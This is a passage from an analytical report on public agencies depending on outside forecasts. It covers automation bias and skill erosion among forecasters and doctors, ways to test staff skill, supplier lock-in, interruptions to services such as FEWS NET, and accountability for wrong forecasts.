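An archive of a supplier's forecasts helps an agency only if somebody there can recognise a bad forecast and is willing to reject it. Suppose an analyst in a food ministry reads field reports of a pest destroying the maize but passes on a model's forecast of a good harvest anyway. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. If the analyst does this for years and can no longer estimate a harvest from field reports, that is skill erosion. A successor who arrives after the model may never learn to do so.

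The ministry publishes the model's figure whether its analyst has automation bias, has lost skill, or never learned the skill at all. These cases look the same from outside but need different remedies. The first analyst needs a reason to speak up, the second needs practice, and the third needs a teacher and field data to learn from.

### Weather offices and computer guidance

Weather forecasters have worked with computer models since the late 1950s. Leonard Snellman, who headed scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that forecasters could come to work, accept the computer's guidance, put it into words and go home without using their knowledge of meteorology. He wrote that they were becoming "communicators" rather than meteorologists, and he called the slow spread of this habit "meteorological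 cancer".

Snellman put part of the blame on incentives. Managers usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right. So forecasters were safer copying the guidance even when they suspected an error in it.

As evidence, he pointed to Chicago, where forecasts had become slightly less accurate over six years before improving again, though he admitted that he would need more information to be confident of the cause. A programme in his own region gives better evidence. Every week from December 1975, the region scored each office's rain probabilities against the computer's and ranked the offices by how much they improved on them. That winter, the forecasters improved on the computer's forecasts by more than ever before in the later forecast periods, which ran to about 40 hours ahead.

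Forecasters who had lost a skill would be unlikely to regain it within one winter. They probably still had it but had not been using it, which suggests automation bias rather than skill erosion. The evidence is limited because there was no comparison region and Snellman was defending the forecaster's role. Other things had also changed, and he credited some of the success of the top office, San Francisco, to its animated satellite pictures.

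The region also scored airport forecasts. The computer guidance correctly forecast 11 per cent of the occasions when cloud came down below 1,000 feet, and the forecasters 28 per cent. Yet the two scored about equally under the weather service's standard method. A manager who relied on that method would have concluded that the staff added nothing, although they were better at warning of the conditions that most affect pilots.

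### What human forecasters add now

Forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center start from several models and adjust them. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues measured how much this improved forecasts for days with at least an inch of rain. They used the threat score, which is correct warnings divided by the sum of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms. Over two decades, the forecasters' next-day scores were 20 to 40 per cent better than those of two American models. From 2008 to 2012 they were 5 to 15 per cent better than the European model's, and this lead nearly doubled over those years.

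However, the best automated product, which combined many models and corrected them for past errors, was statistically level with the forecasters in 2012, even for rain of three inches or more. Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, note that simple averages of machine guidance had done particularly well against people in forecasting contests. Ruth, Myrick and Peroutka, in *Developing the National Blend of Models for National Weather Service Operations*, report that an automated blend generally outperformed the weather service's official forecast grid. Their test favoured the blend, because they scored it against the same analysis they had used to tune it.

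The most recent evidence comes from hurricane forecasting, where the US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in real time in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the agency's forecasters predicted the tracks of Atlantic storms more accurately than every model and combination of models except Google DeepMind's model, which was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters' average errors were 15 to 30 per cent below those of the previous five years.

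DeepMind's lead has since grown. By early September 2026 its track forecasts were up to 30 per cent better than the official ones five days ahead, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The official forecasts were still steadier. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's predicted track jumped about while the official one moved gradually east. The centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours. A ministry signing a grain contract has the same reason to want a steady forecast.

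These comparisons show that the best automated guidance now matches or beats people at much routine forecasting. They provide little evidence about whether forecasters are losing skill, because models can catch up by improving even if people stay just as good. Testing for skill erosion requires forecasts that people make without seeing the model's, but official forecasters see the model's forecasts before issuing their own.

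### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with factories and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation could damage operators' skills. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, whose job is then to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But skills weaken without use, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after years of watching. Since people usually have to take over when conditions are abnormal, the operator needs more skill than before but has less.

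Suppose a harvest model works well for nine years and fails in the tenth, which is also likely to be the hardest year to estimate. An analyst who has relied on the model must then make a first serious estimate, without the practice of having made nine earlier ones and learned how each turned out.

Bainbridge also described how people can fail to develop a skill at all. She argued that people gain useful knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. The people then supervising automated plants had once run them by hand, and she wrote that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Snellman quotes a similar worry from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist. Forecasters no longer met each day to discuss the weather map, and Sawyer wondered whether those who had only learned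 the theory understood the atmosphere as well. Neither Bainbridge nor Sawyer measured this effect, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for automation bias.

Some of her argument does not apply to planners. A pilot may have seconds to take over, while a food ministry usually has weeks to telephone its district officers. Her argument about practice applies more strongly to planners, because an operator sees the effect of an action within minutes, while a harvest analyst waits months.

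She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control, and she recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously. When Mozambique's malaria model lost its climate data, it instead went on producing plausible forecasts from past cases. An agency can ask its supplier to send an error message instead of a forecast when an important input is missing.

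If an agency adopts a model because it forecasts better than the staff do, it is unclear on what grounds they should overrule it. Bainbridge saw this difficulty with automation, and thought that people in this position could only judge whether a machine's decisions were broadly acceptable. A planner's best grounds for overruling a forecast are usually facts missing from the model's data, such as a closed road or a new pest.

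### Do officials accept whatever the machine produces?

Experiments on public decisions have found less blind trust than theories of automation bias predict. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, studied Dutch police officers who received AI recommendations. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust.

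Other researchers gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm did not follow it more than those who believed it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again the source of the advice, machine or person, made no significant difference.

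An official who follows a model only when it agrees with their own opinion will make the same decisions as without it. If the official judges the need for food aid correctly in 60 of 100 districts, and the model does so in 80, the official will still be right in only 60. The teacher experiment also suggests that an official who believes a certain region always exaggerates its hunger may readily accept a model's low forecast for that region and question a high one.

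These results are reassuring only for agencies whose staff have something to compare with the forecast. Police officers have professional experience, and the participants who judged teachers had other evidence. A planner with no field reports has no independent opinion that the forecast could contradict, and so may accept every figure even without being biased, because no other evidence is available.

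### The endoscopy study

The best-known recent evidence that working with AI can weaken unaided performance comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

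Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 examinations. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. The results with AI give this explanation some support, because doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original rate. In a randomised trial, the same device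 had raised detection by about 20 per cent in relative terms. If it did so here, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 21 per cent of these patients without it, close to the 22.4 per cent they found in examinations without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues offer the opposite interpretation, that AI looks so good in trials partly because doctors who are used to it perform worse without it. Only a trial that measures doctors' unaided performance in comparable patients before and after they start using AI could settle the question, and Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes an outside expert who also advised caution about blaming AI alone. Some later evidence is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's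 findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal".

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost their skill. Three months is a short time for people with an average of almost 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on the AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment on mammograms in which doctors detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. If inattention was the cause, the remedy is much easier than retraining.

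The main difference for planners is that they get less feedback. The study needed 1,443 examinations to detect a 6-point drop. Suppose a ministry's staff are right in 70 per cent of their district forecasts, and this falls to 60 per cent after a model arrives. To have a good chance of detecting the fall, the ministry would need about 350 unaided forecasts from before the model and 350 from after. At 50 district forecasts a year, that would take seven years before and seven years after, or longer if one drought causes errors in many districts at once. Planners may therefore lose skill without anyone noticing, but because their feedback is slow, many never had the chance to become as skilled at forecasting as these doctors were at finding adenomas.

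### Little skill to lose

One objection is that an agency with two overworked analysts and no working weather stations has little forecasting skill to lose, so a good outside forecast should benefit it with almost no downside. The Polish results appear to support this, since detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest.

| Centre | Adenomas found before AI (% of patients) | Found after, without AI (% of patients) | Change (percentage points) |
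|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 21 | −8 |
| 2 | 22 | 21 | −1 |
| 3 | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| 4 | 23 | 19 | −4 |

Chance could produce much of this pattern. A centre that was lucky in its first three months will look unusually good before it adopts the AI and closer to average afterwards, whether or not anyone loses skill. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this. The objection is still largely right about forecasting itself, and refusing a better forecast to protect a poor one would be a mistake.

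Staff who make poor forecasts often do other work that a model depends on. A district officer who estimates the harvest has to visit fields, weigh samples and talk to farmers. If a ministry stops the estimates because a satellite model is better, it can easily stop the visits too. Nigeria's partners, for example, presented their platform as a replacement for field inspections. Without the visits, both the ministry and the supplier lose the field data they use as ground truth.

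Staff who stop visiting districts gradually lose their field knowledge in the same way. In Sierra Leone, agency staff's field knowledge included which clinics were closed, information that a population estimate could not provide.

A weak human forecast can also improve a strong machine forecast, provided the two make different mistakes. Suppose a model's typical error for a district's harvest is 10 per cent and an officer's is 20 per cent, and the errors are independent. An average that gives the model a weight of 80 per cent and the officer 20 per cent has a typical error of:

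√((0.8 × 10)² + (0.2 × 20)²) = √80 ≈ 8.9 per cent

The officer's forecast is only half as accurate as the model's, but combining the two still cuts the model's error by about a tenth. Giving the officer's forecast too much weight increases the error, which rises to 12.6 per cent at a weight of 60 per cent. The gain also shrinks if both rely on the same faulty official statistics, and it disappears if the officer looks at the model's figure first and copies it.

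The agency also loses the chance to learn. Two analysts who make poor estimates every season and see the results may become good forecasters, and training partnerships can help them. If they only receive AI forecasts, the agency will still have little forecasting skill in ten years.

### The record-first test

An agency can test for all three problems by asking staff to write down their own forecast before they see the machine's. Staff then look at the machine's forecast and issue a final one, which may differ from both. When the outcome is known, the agency scores all three forecasts against a baseline.

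The US hurricane centre's method is a good model for the scoring. Its formula for skill is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Comparing forecasts with the baseline also partly adjusts for some years being harder to forecast than others. Between 1990 and 2009, the errors of the centre's simple baseline explained 67 per cent of the year-to-year variation in the errors of its own day-ahead forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues also compare forecasts only on the same cases. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025, so they excluded those storms from the comparison for all forecasts. Without this rule, a supplier or an analyst could gain an advantage by skipping difficult cases. When the centre issues a special update, it still scores the original forecast.

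Suppose a health ministry runs the test on weekly dengue cases in one province and uses the previous week's count as the baseline. The table gives the average error in number of cases.

| Forecast | Error in year 1 | Skill in year 1 | Error in year 3 | Skill in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 0% | 40 | 0% |
| Staff, before seeing the model | 34 | 15% | 38 | 5% |
| Model | 26 | 35% | 26 | 35% |
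| Staff, after seeing the model | 24 | 40% | 26 | 35% |

In the first year, the staff's own forecasts were worse than the model's, but the staff improved on the model when they combined its forecasts with what they knew. By the third year, their own forecasts were barely better than the baseline and no longer improved the model's. The published forecast was only two cases worse, so without the record the ministry would probably not have noticed the decline.

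A record of staff members' own forecasts, the model's forecasts and the final ones can help an agency distinguish between several problems. Staff whose own forecasts stay good but whose final ones repeat the model's are deferring to it too much. Falling scores among experienced staff suggest that they are losing skill. If recruits never do better than the baseline, they are not learning the skill, or the task may be too hard for anyone with the available data. The record may also show that staff are making the model's forecasts worse by changing them, in which case they should defer more.

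Yearly forecasts produce too few scores to show whether staff are keeping their skill, but staff can also practise on past seasons. The agency can give them the rainfall, prices and field reports for an old season, hide the year and place, and ask them to forecast the harvest before showing them the model's hindcast. Bainbridge recommended simulators for a similar purpose, because they can give trainees experience of rare events that the trainer knows about but they do not. Staff may recognise a famous famine, so less well-known years make a better test.

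The extra work is a burden for a small office. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made their own decisions and then had to check the computer's too. Snellman's region limited the work by scoring only two stations for each forecast area. A food ministry could choose three districts and ask one officer in each for a single figure, a probability and a sentence of reasons. It should use the results to decide where staff need practice, not to punish individuals for wrong forecasts. Punishment would recreate the incentive that Snellman described, and staff would try to see the model's forecast before writing down their own.

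## Lock-in, and what happens when a supplier stops

An agency is locked in when leaving its supplier would cost more than staying, even if a better or cheaper one exists. It may therefore keep its supplier even after scoring shows that another's forecasts are better. Lock-in also leaves the agency badly placed if the supplier stops providing the service. The United States has twice interrupted FEWS NET, the hunger forecasting service it funds, and both times users had to rely on whatever else they had.

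### How agencies get locked in

Lock-in often begins with the agency's own data. A supplier that cleans a ministry's harvest records may store them in its own format, with its own codes for crops and places. Suppose it divides the country into 300 zones, while the ministry works with 80 districts. If the ministry changes suppliers and has ten years of figures by zone but no map of the zones, it cannot convert them to districts, and the new supplier has to start from whatever other records the ministry kept.

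An agency depends more on its supplier when the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the supplier's computers. The agency receives the results, but it cannot rerun last year's forecast, keep an older version of the model or produce new forecasts once its access ends. Agencies with no technical staff have the most reason to accept hosting because it is convenient, and they also have the fewest alternatives.

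A decision threshold fits only the data product for which officials chose it. Suppose a ministry releases drought aid when a satellite product puts the season's rainfall below 250 millimetres. If that product's seasonal totals are normally distributed with a mean of 300 millimetres and a standard deviation of 60, the ministry releases aid about one year in five. A rival product consistently records 10 per cent more rain. If the ministry switched to it and kept the same threshold, it would release aid only about one year in nine, although the weather had not changed. The equivalent threshold is 275 millimetres, but the ministry would need many years of figures from both products to calculate it.

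Staff who have used one model for years learn its usual errors. A forecaster may know that it predicts the rains too early in the north, and may correct for this without ever writing it down. That knowledge does not apply to a different model, so an agency's forecasts can get worse for a season or two after it switches, even if the new model is better.

Exclusive contracts may forbid the agency to use a competing forecast, so it can never compare two forecasts for the same season. They may also give one company sole use of the agency's records. No rival could then train a model on local harvests, and the agency would have no other supplier to switch to.

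Donors also increase lock-in when they pay for a service but not for a replacement. An agency that gets forecasts free can hardly justify spending scarce money on a second source or on training staff to produce its own. When the grant ends, the agency loses the service and has no alternative.

Relying on outside forecasts could also leave an agency without the measurements it would need to switch suppliers. In the World Bank's *Four conditions for AI in weather forecasts to deliver for development*, Stéphane Hallegatte, the Bank's chief climate economist, warns that private AI forecasts could weaken public bodies and divert their budgets, although these bodies are often the only ones paying for basic data collection. A finance ministry might stop maintaining rain gauges because a company sells forecasts for less, and a rival company would then have no local data to train its own model.

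Hallegatte presents this as a risk and documents no case of it. The opposite could happen if governments required companies that use public data to contribute money or equipment to collecting it. Hallegatte advises introducing new systems quickly but retiring old ones cautiously, because overlapping systems help catch errors. Running both costs more, but it would also give a ministry the two sets of figures it needs to reset its thresholds.

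### The switching rule

A simple rule describes when a locked-in agency stays with its supplier:

yearly saving from a rival × contract years < switching cost

Suppose a rival supplier would save a ministry $100,000 a year over a three-year contract, but switching would cost $400,000. The total saving is $300,000, so the ministry keeps paying its current supplier's higher price. Switching would break even over a four-year contract and save a net $100,000 over a five-year one.

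The switching cost is largely the price of undoing the ties. The ministry's $400,000 might consist of these items:

| Item | Cost ($) |
|---|---|
| Converting old records | 120,000 |
| Running both forecasts for a season | 100,000 |
| Retraining staff | 80,000 |
| Resetting thresholds | 60,000 |
| Exit fee | 40,000 |
| Total | 400,000 |

If the ministry had kept its records in an ordinary format, it would not have to pay the first $120,000. Switching would then cost $280,000, less than the saving, so the ministry should leave.

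The supplier can also work out that, with a switching cost of $400,000 and a three-year contract, it can charge up to about $133,000 a year more than its rival before the ministry would save money by leaving. It already charges $100,000 more, so it could raise its price by about another $33,000 a year. Lock-in can therefore cost an agency money even if it never wants to change supplier.

The saving should include the value of better decisions as well as lower fees. If the rival's forecasts would also save the ministry $50,000 a year on unnecessary grain imports, the total saving over three years is $450,000 and switching is worthwhile.

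Agencies can go wrong with this rule because a contract is usually much shorter than the time for which they will need forecasts. A ministry that applies it at every renewal will never switch, and after four contracts it will have paid $1.2 million more than the rival would have charged, to avoid a one-time cost of $400,000. Over 12 years, the ministry should switch at once if the rival will stay cheaper and stay in business, but that is hardly certain. A company that offers a low price to win a contract can raise it once the ministry is locked in again.

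An agency that gets its forecasts free would never save money by switching to a paid rival. Keeping the free forecasts is reasonable while the donor keeps paying, but comparing prices leaves out the chance that the donor stops. For example, if losing the forecast with no replacement would cost the agency $2 million, and the chance of this is 10 per cent a year, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. A backup costing $50,000 a year would be worth buying if it prevented more than a quarter of that loss.

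### FEWS NET goes offline

The United States set up FEWS NET in 1985 after famines in East and West Africa. Its analysts forecast where people will go hungry, using crop reports, market prices, satellite images and local knowledge, and they publish the results free. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, paid for the service, and contractors ran it.

FEWS NET (2025) describes its forecasts as a guide to how much food the US government should buy from American farmers and where to send it. In 2023 the government bought $2.1 billion worth of this food to help more than 45 million people in 35 countries. Aid groups used the forecasts to move supplies into place before crises. In NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026), a former adviser says that in 2024 the reports helped USAID choose which towns and counties in Sudan's Nuba Mountains to send food to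 by air. Researchers also relied on the service, for instance to train the hunger models described earlier.

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and FEWS NET went offline. Users lost the website's maps and data as well as new reports. According to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online*, the service used to publish dozens of reports a year, but it published only one, in May, before it returned in June. By then its management was moving to the State Department.

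FEWS NET called this a "brief pause", but also said its teams would have to fill gaps in data collection. An analyst who returns in June can still download satellite images taken in March, but can no longer record what maize cost at a market that month. Unless another organisation recorded that price, it is lost, and analysts in later years will not be able to compare prices with March 2025.

FEWS NET's reporting also took longer to recover than its website. In January 2026, the site's global page still showed a map based on projections from October 2024, which had run only to May 2025. A notice on the page explained this, but a planner who copied the map without the notice would have been using forecasts that had expired eight months earlier.

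### The pause on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen

Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who now heads the charity Refugees International, was flying to Somalia in early August 2026 when he opened FEWS NET's map and saw only a grey outline of the country. The Somalia page showed no updates after July. On 14 August FEWS NET published its regular brief on the countries with the greatest need for food aid and left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen.

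These countries account for a large share of the world's hunger. In June, FEWS NET (2026) had projected that 115 to 125 million people would need food aid across the countries it covers. It expected Yemen to account for more than 10 per cent of them and Afghanistan for 5 to 10 per cent, or at least 17 million people between them. It also expected more people to need aid in Somalia than a year earlier.

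The State Department told NPR that reporting on individual countries had always increased or decreased with need, policy priorities, access and cost. Konyndyk suspected that the administration did not want its own system to document the effects of its aid cuts, which had affected all three countries. The choice of countries fits that suspicion, and FEWS NET had also stopped reporting on Gaza in the autumn of 2025. But the administration also cut aid to many countries that FEWS NET continued to cover, so the pattern is only suggestive.

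For an official in Mogadishu, the motive made little practical difference, because Washington could drop Somalia without asking its government.

Several organisations protested, including the Rockefeller Foundation. On 31 August the State Department said that FEWS NET would resume reporting on all three countries in September, but it is unclear whether it fully did so. The service itself kept running, and in November it forecast emergency levels of hunger in parts of three northern regions of Ethiopia in early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Drought, Conflict Threaten Emergency-Level Food Insecurity in Tigray, Amhara, Afar* (2026).

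The evidence on the three countries is indirect. The World Bank's *Food Security Update* for October 2026 links to FEWS NET's Somalia page when it mentions a continuing risk of famine there. That suggests the page was in use, but it doesn't establish that FEWS NET had added anything new since the summer. For Yemen, the Bank links to a World Food Programme statement instead, which is consistent with a continuing gap, though the Bank may have just preferred that statement.

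### What filled the gap

Planners could still use the forecasts that FEWS NET had made before the pause. *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026), its June outlook for Somalia, ran to January 2027 and warned of that risk if flooding was extreme. *Seasonal gains insufficient to improve Emergency (IPC Phase 4) outcomes* (2026) was its June outlook for Yemen. Without updates, however, planners could not tell whether the flooding or the harvest was turning out as FEWS NET had assumed.

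Somalia also had a national source, its statistics bureau's *Joint Monitoring Report* (2026), which uses statistical modelling to identify districts where hunger could worsen. The June edition recorded 132 critical alerts for May, up from 14 a year earlier, and estimated that 3.9 million people lived in areas at risk of emergency conditions or worse. It ranked Bay, the region around the city of Baidoa, second among the five regions in greatest danger.

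The next international warning also focused on Baidoa. In September the UN-backed partnership behind the IPC scale estimated that 5.1 million Somalis faced acute food insecurity, 50% more than a year earlier. IPC's *A new risk of Famine arises* (2026) projected that nearly 26,000 displaced people in Baidoa would be in phase 5, the worst, by the end of the year, and that displaced people there would be at risk of famine if flooding and displacement were severe. The national report had therefore drawn attention to the right region three months earlier. It was less useful for ordering food, because planners also need to know how many people will be hungry and for how long.

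In November IPC reviewed its Baidoa projection and found that the risk of famine had fallen. allAfrica's *Famine Risk Decreases in Baidoa* (2026) reports that this lowered the national estimate for October to December from 5.4 to 5.3 million, and that displaced people in Baidoa were still in phase 4. IPC did not update its September projections for the rest of Somalia, so planners there had no new figures.

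Afghanistan and Yemen also had other sources. In October IPC put the number of Afghans facing acute food insecurity at 15.9 million, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan faces record hunger levels amid rampant rights violations* (2026). allAfrica's *El Niño Adds New Hunger Hotspots* (2026) reports that in November the WFP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) listed Somalia and Yemen among the places of highest concern in their Hunger Hotspots report, which covered 16 hotspots, up from 13 in June.

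These sources are not interchangeable, because they differ in how far ahead they look and how often they appear:

| Source | Run by | How often | How far ahead it looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET, Somalia, June 2026 | US government | Monthly updates | To January 2027, seven months |
| IPC, Somalia, September 2026 | UN-backed partnership | Varies by country | To December 2026, three months |
| Hunger Hotspots, November 2026 | FAO and WFP | Twice a year | To May 2027, six months |

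Suppose buying, shipping and distributing food takes five months. IPC's September analysis would come too late for officials to order the food in time. Hunger Hotspots would be early enough but might be almost six months old by the time officials needed it. FEWS NET's forecasts reached far enough ahead and were updated every month. In 2025 it described itself as the only global programme to do both.

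The alternatives are also open to political pressure. IPC analyses normally involve the country's own officials, and governments are often reluctant to have a crisis declared a famine. Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told NPR that a system loses its credibility if governments can interfere with it. FEWS NET depends on the US government, which exposes it to a different kind of interference. When both cover a country, a government that wants to hide a famine has to influence two systems instead of one. This check is imperfect because FEWS NET is also an IPC partner, and its analysts have taken part in IPC's work.

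In Somalia, the loss of food probably did much more harm than the loss of forecasts. With American money, the WFP had fed about 2 million Somalis a month. By August 2026, according to Konyndyk, it was feeding 350,000 on half rations, which is less than a tenth as much food. A forecast cannot change a delivery that nobody will pay for, just as it cannot change the delivery of mosquito nets bought on a fixed schedule. But shortages also make it more important to choose well whom to feed. If the WFP can feed only one in 15 of the Somalis who are short of food, it needs to know where hunger is worst now, and a forecast from June becomes less reliable every month.

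### The end of American funding for household surveys

The US government also ended its funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys in February 2025. Since 1984 the programme had helped more than 90 countries interview households about births, deaths, vaccination and nutrition. National statistical offices generally did the fieldwork, while an American contractor, ICF, helped them design samples, train interviewers and process the data.

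Health forecasts often rely on the surveys, which are not forecasts themselves. Suppose a country of 10 million people had 40 births per 1,000 people at its last survey, and the rate has since fallen to 34. It now has 340,000 births a year. If the health ministry has no new survey and uses the old rate, it will order vaccines for 400,000 babies, almost 18 per cent too many. It may then mistake the unused doses for a sign that parents are refusing vaccines.

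A statistical office lost less here than an agency loses when a hosted forecast goes offline. It still had its interviewers, the published questionnaires and the reports from past surveys, and UNICEF supported a similar series of household surveys. It lacked money for fieldwork and, in many cases, the specialists who designed the samples and processed the data. The Gates Foundation could later pay to finish some of the surveys under way because the staff and methods still existed. Even so, those countries had replaced one outside funder with another that could also change its priorities.

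### Commercial and technical withdrawal

In 2008 Google began estimating the spread of flu from people's searches. It added dengue in 2011 and eventually covered ten countries, including Bolivia, Indonesia and the Philippines. In August 2015 the company stopped publishing new estimates. It left the old ones online and offered its search data to research institutions, naming three in the United States. No other organisation could have continued the service in the same form, because only Google had the searches.

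Google's decision probably did little damage to flu monitoring, because its estimates were not very good. David Lazer and colleagues found in 2014 that Google had overestimated flu-related doctor visits in 100 of the 108 weeks after August 2011. Its typical error was 0.49 percentage points, while a simple projection from official figures that were already weeks old had an error of 0.31. Combining Google's estimates with the official figures cut the error to 0.23, so the search data were a useful addition. When Google stopped, a health ministry that had kept its own case reports would have lost only that small improvement, but one that had neglected them because the estimates were free would have lost its only source.

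Rwanda's experience with Babylon, a British digital health company, was more disruptive. Babylon provided medical consultations by phone rather than forecasts, but the government depended on it in a similar way. Its Rwandan service, Babyl, started in 2016, and the government signed a ten-year agreement with the company in 2020. More than 2 million of Rwanda's roughly 13 million people registered. After Babylon collapsed in August 2023, another company bought its British business, but the Rwandan service closed with about seven years left on the agreement.

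A long contract is little protection against insolvency, since a bankrupt company cannot provide the service and often cannot pay compensation. Rwanda's ten-year agreement with Babylon may even have left the country more exposed, because a government that expects long service has less reason to prepare a replacement. Rwanda could have foreseen the trouble, because Babylon was listed on the New York Stock Exchange and its published accounts showed heavy losses.

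A service can also stop because a machine breaks. In December 2021 a power fault disabled Sentinel-1B, one of two European satellites that supplied free radar images, which crop mappers use to see through cloud. The pair could image the same place every six days, but the remaining satellite took 12. Over a 90-day growing season, a field might appear in seven images instead of 15, and a model that needed frequent images to track crop growth would become less accurate. Europe did not launch a replacement until December 2024.

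These services differed in who could have kept them going, which affects how an agency should prepare:

| Service | Cause of the interruption | Who could have kept it going |
|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET | US aid freeze | Another funder, by hiring the analysts |
| Demographic and Health Surveys | US aid cuts | Another funder, as one foundation partly did |
| Google Flu and Dengue Trends | Company decision | Only Google |
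| Babylon in Rwanda | Insolvency | A buyer for the Rwandan business |
| Sentinel-1B | Power fault in orbit | Nobody, until a new satellite was in orbit |

An agency that depends on a donor's service can look for a second funder in advance. A second funder would not have helped users of Google's estimates, who needed data of their own. The best protection against a technical failure is a model that can run on other inputs, even if less accurately.

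### Unannounced changes to the model

A supplier can also change its model without telling anyone, and the agency may not notice because the forecasts still arrive on time and in the same format. Changes outside the forecasting model can affect the forecasts too. In 2011 and 2012 Google altered its search engine to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses. Lazer and colleagues thought this had probably led more people to search for flu, and so raised the Google Flu Trends estimates, although there was no more flu than before.

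Even an improvement to a forecast can do harm if the agency does not know about it. Suppose that when a supplier forecasts a 0.6 probability of drought, drought follows only 40 per cent of the time, and a ministry has learned to correct for this by multiplying every forecast by two-thirds. Protecting a district costs $3 million and avoids a loss of $10 million if drought comes, so the ministry acts when the corrected probability is above 0.3. The supplier then fixes the overconfidence, which improves its published accuracy, and correctly forecasts 0.4 in the same conditions. The ministry still applies its own correction, gets 0.27 and does not act. Its average loss in such a season is $4 million, whereas protecting the district would have cost $3 million.

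An agency can test whether a supplier has changed its model by repeating an old forecast. This is a better test than looking for a sudden change in the number of alerts, which a real drought would also cause. If the agency can run the model on inputs of its choice, it can save the data for a few past seasons and rerun them every month. If it receives only finished forecasts, it can ask the supplier to redo one past season with the same data. Some models include random variation, so the agency should first find out how much two runs of the same version normally differ. If the repeated forecast differs from the original by more than that, the model has probably changed, and the agency should check its corrections and thresholds before using the next forecast.

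## Who answers for a wrong forecast

If a supplier changes its model without notice and a ministry then leaves a district unprotected against drought, each can blame the other. The supplier can point out that its new forecast was more accurate, and the ministry can reply that it followed its usual procedure. The farmers who lost their crops may not know whom to ask for an explanation, or whether anyone has to give one.

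### Bovens's test

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, set out a widely used definition of accountability in 2007. An actor, such as a ministry or a company, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, a company that explains and apologises for a bad forecast on its website isn't accountable unless somebody can question the explanation and act on the answer.

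The definition concerns conduct rather than results, which suits forecasting because a drought will sometimes come even when a well-calibrated forecast gave it a low probability. A supplier owes an explanation if its probabilities prove badly calibrated over many forecasts, and so does a ministry that raises a harvest estimate to please its minister, even if the harvest happens to match the estimate.

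The table applies the test to each party that contributes to a decision based on a forecast.

| Party | Conduct to explain | Usual forum | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collector | How staff measured harvests, cases or rain | Managers and the national auditor | Auditors check spending more often than measurements |
| Model builder | Choice of data and method, and known errors | Academic reviewers, or the client under a contract | Reviewers can criticise but cannot order a correction |
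| Host | Outages, missing inputs and unannounced changes | The client, then a court or arbitrator | The contract may exclude liability |
| Donor | What it paid for and the advice it gave | Its own parliament or governing board | The people a bad forecast harms do not elect it |
| Ministry | How it checked and used the forecast | Parliament, auditor and courts | Officials may be unable to explain the model |
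| Minister | The final decision | Cabinet, parliament and voters | The minister can blame all the others |

Bovens discusses the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of working out who is responsible when many people contribute to a decision. A common answer is to hold the head of an organisation responsible for everything their staff do. That can work inside a ministry, because the minister can give staff orders and discipline them. It works less well for a forecast from abroad, because a minister has no such authority over a foreign university or a donor.

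### Malawi's famine of 2001–02

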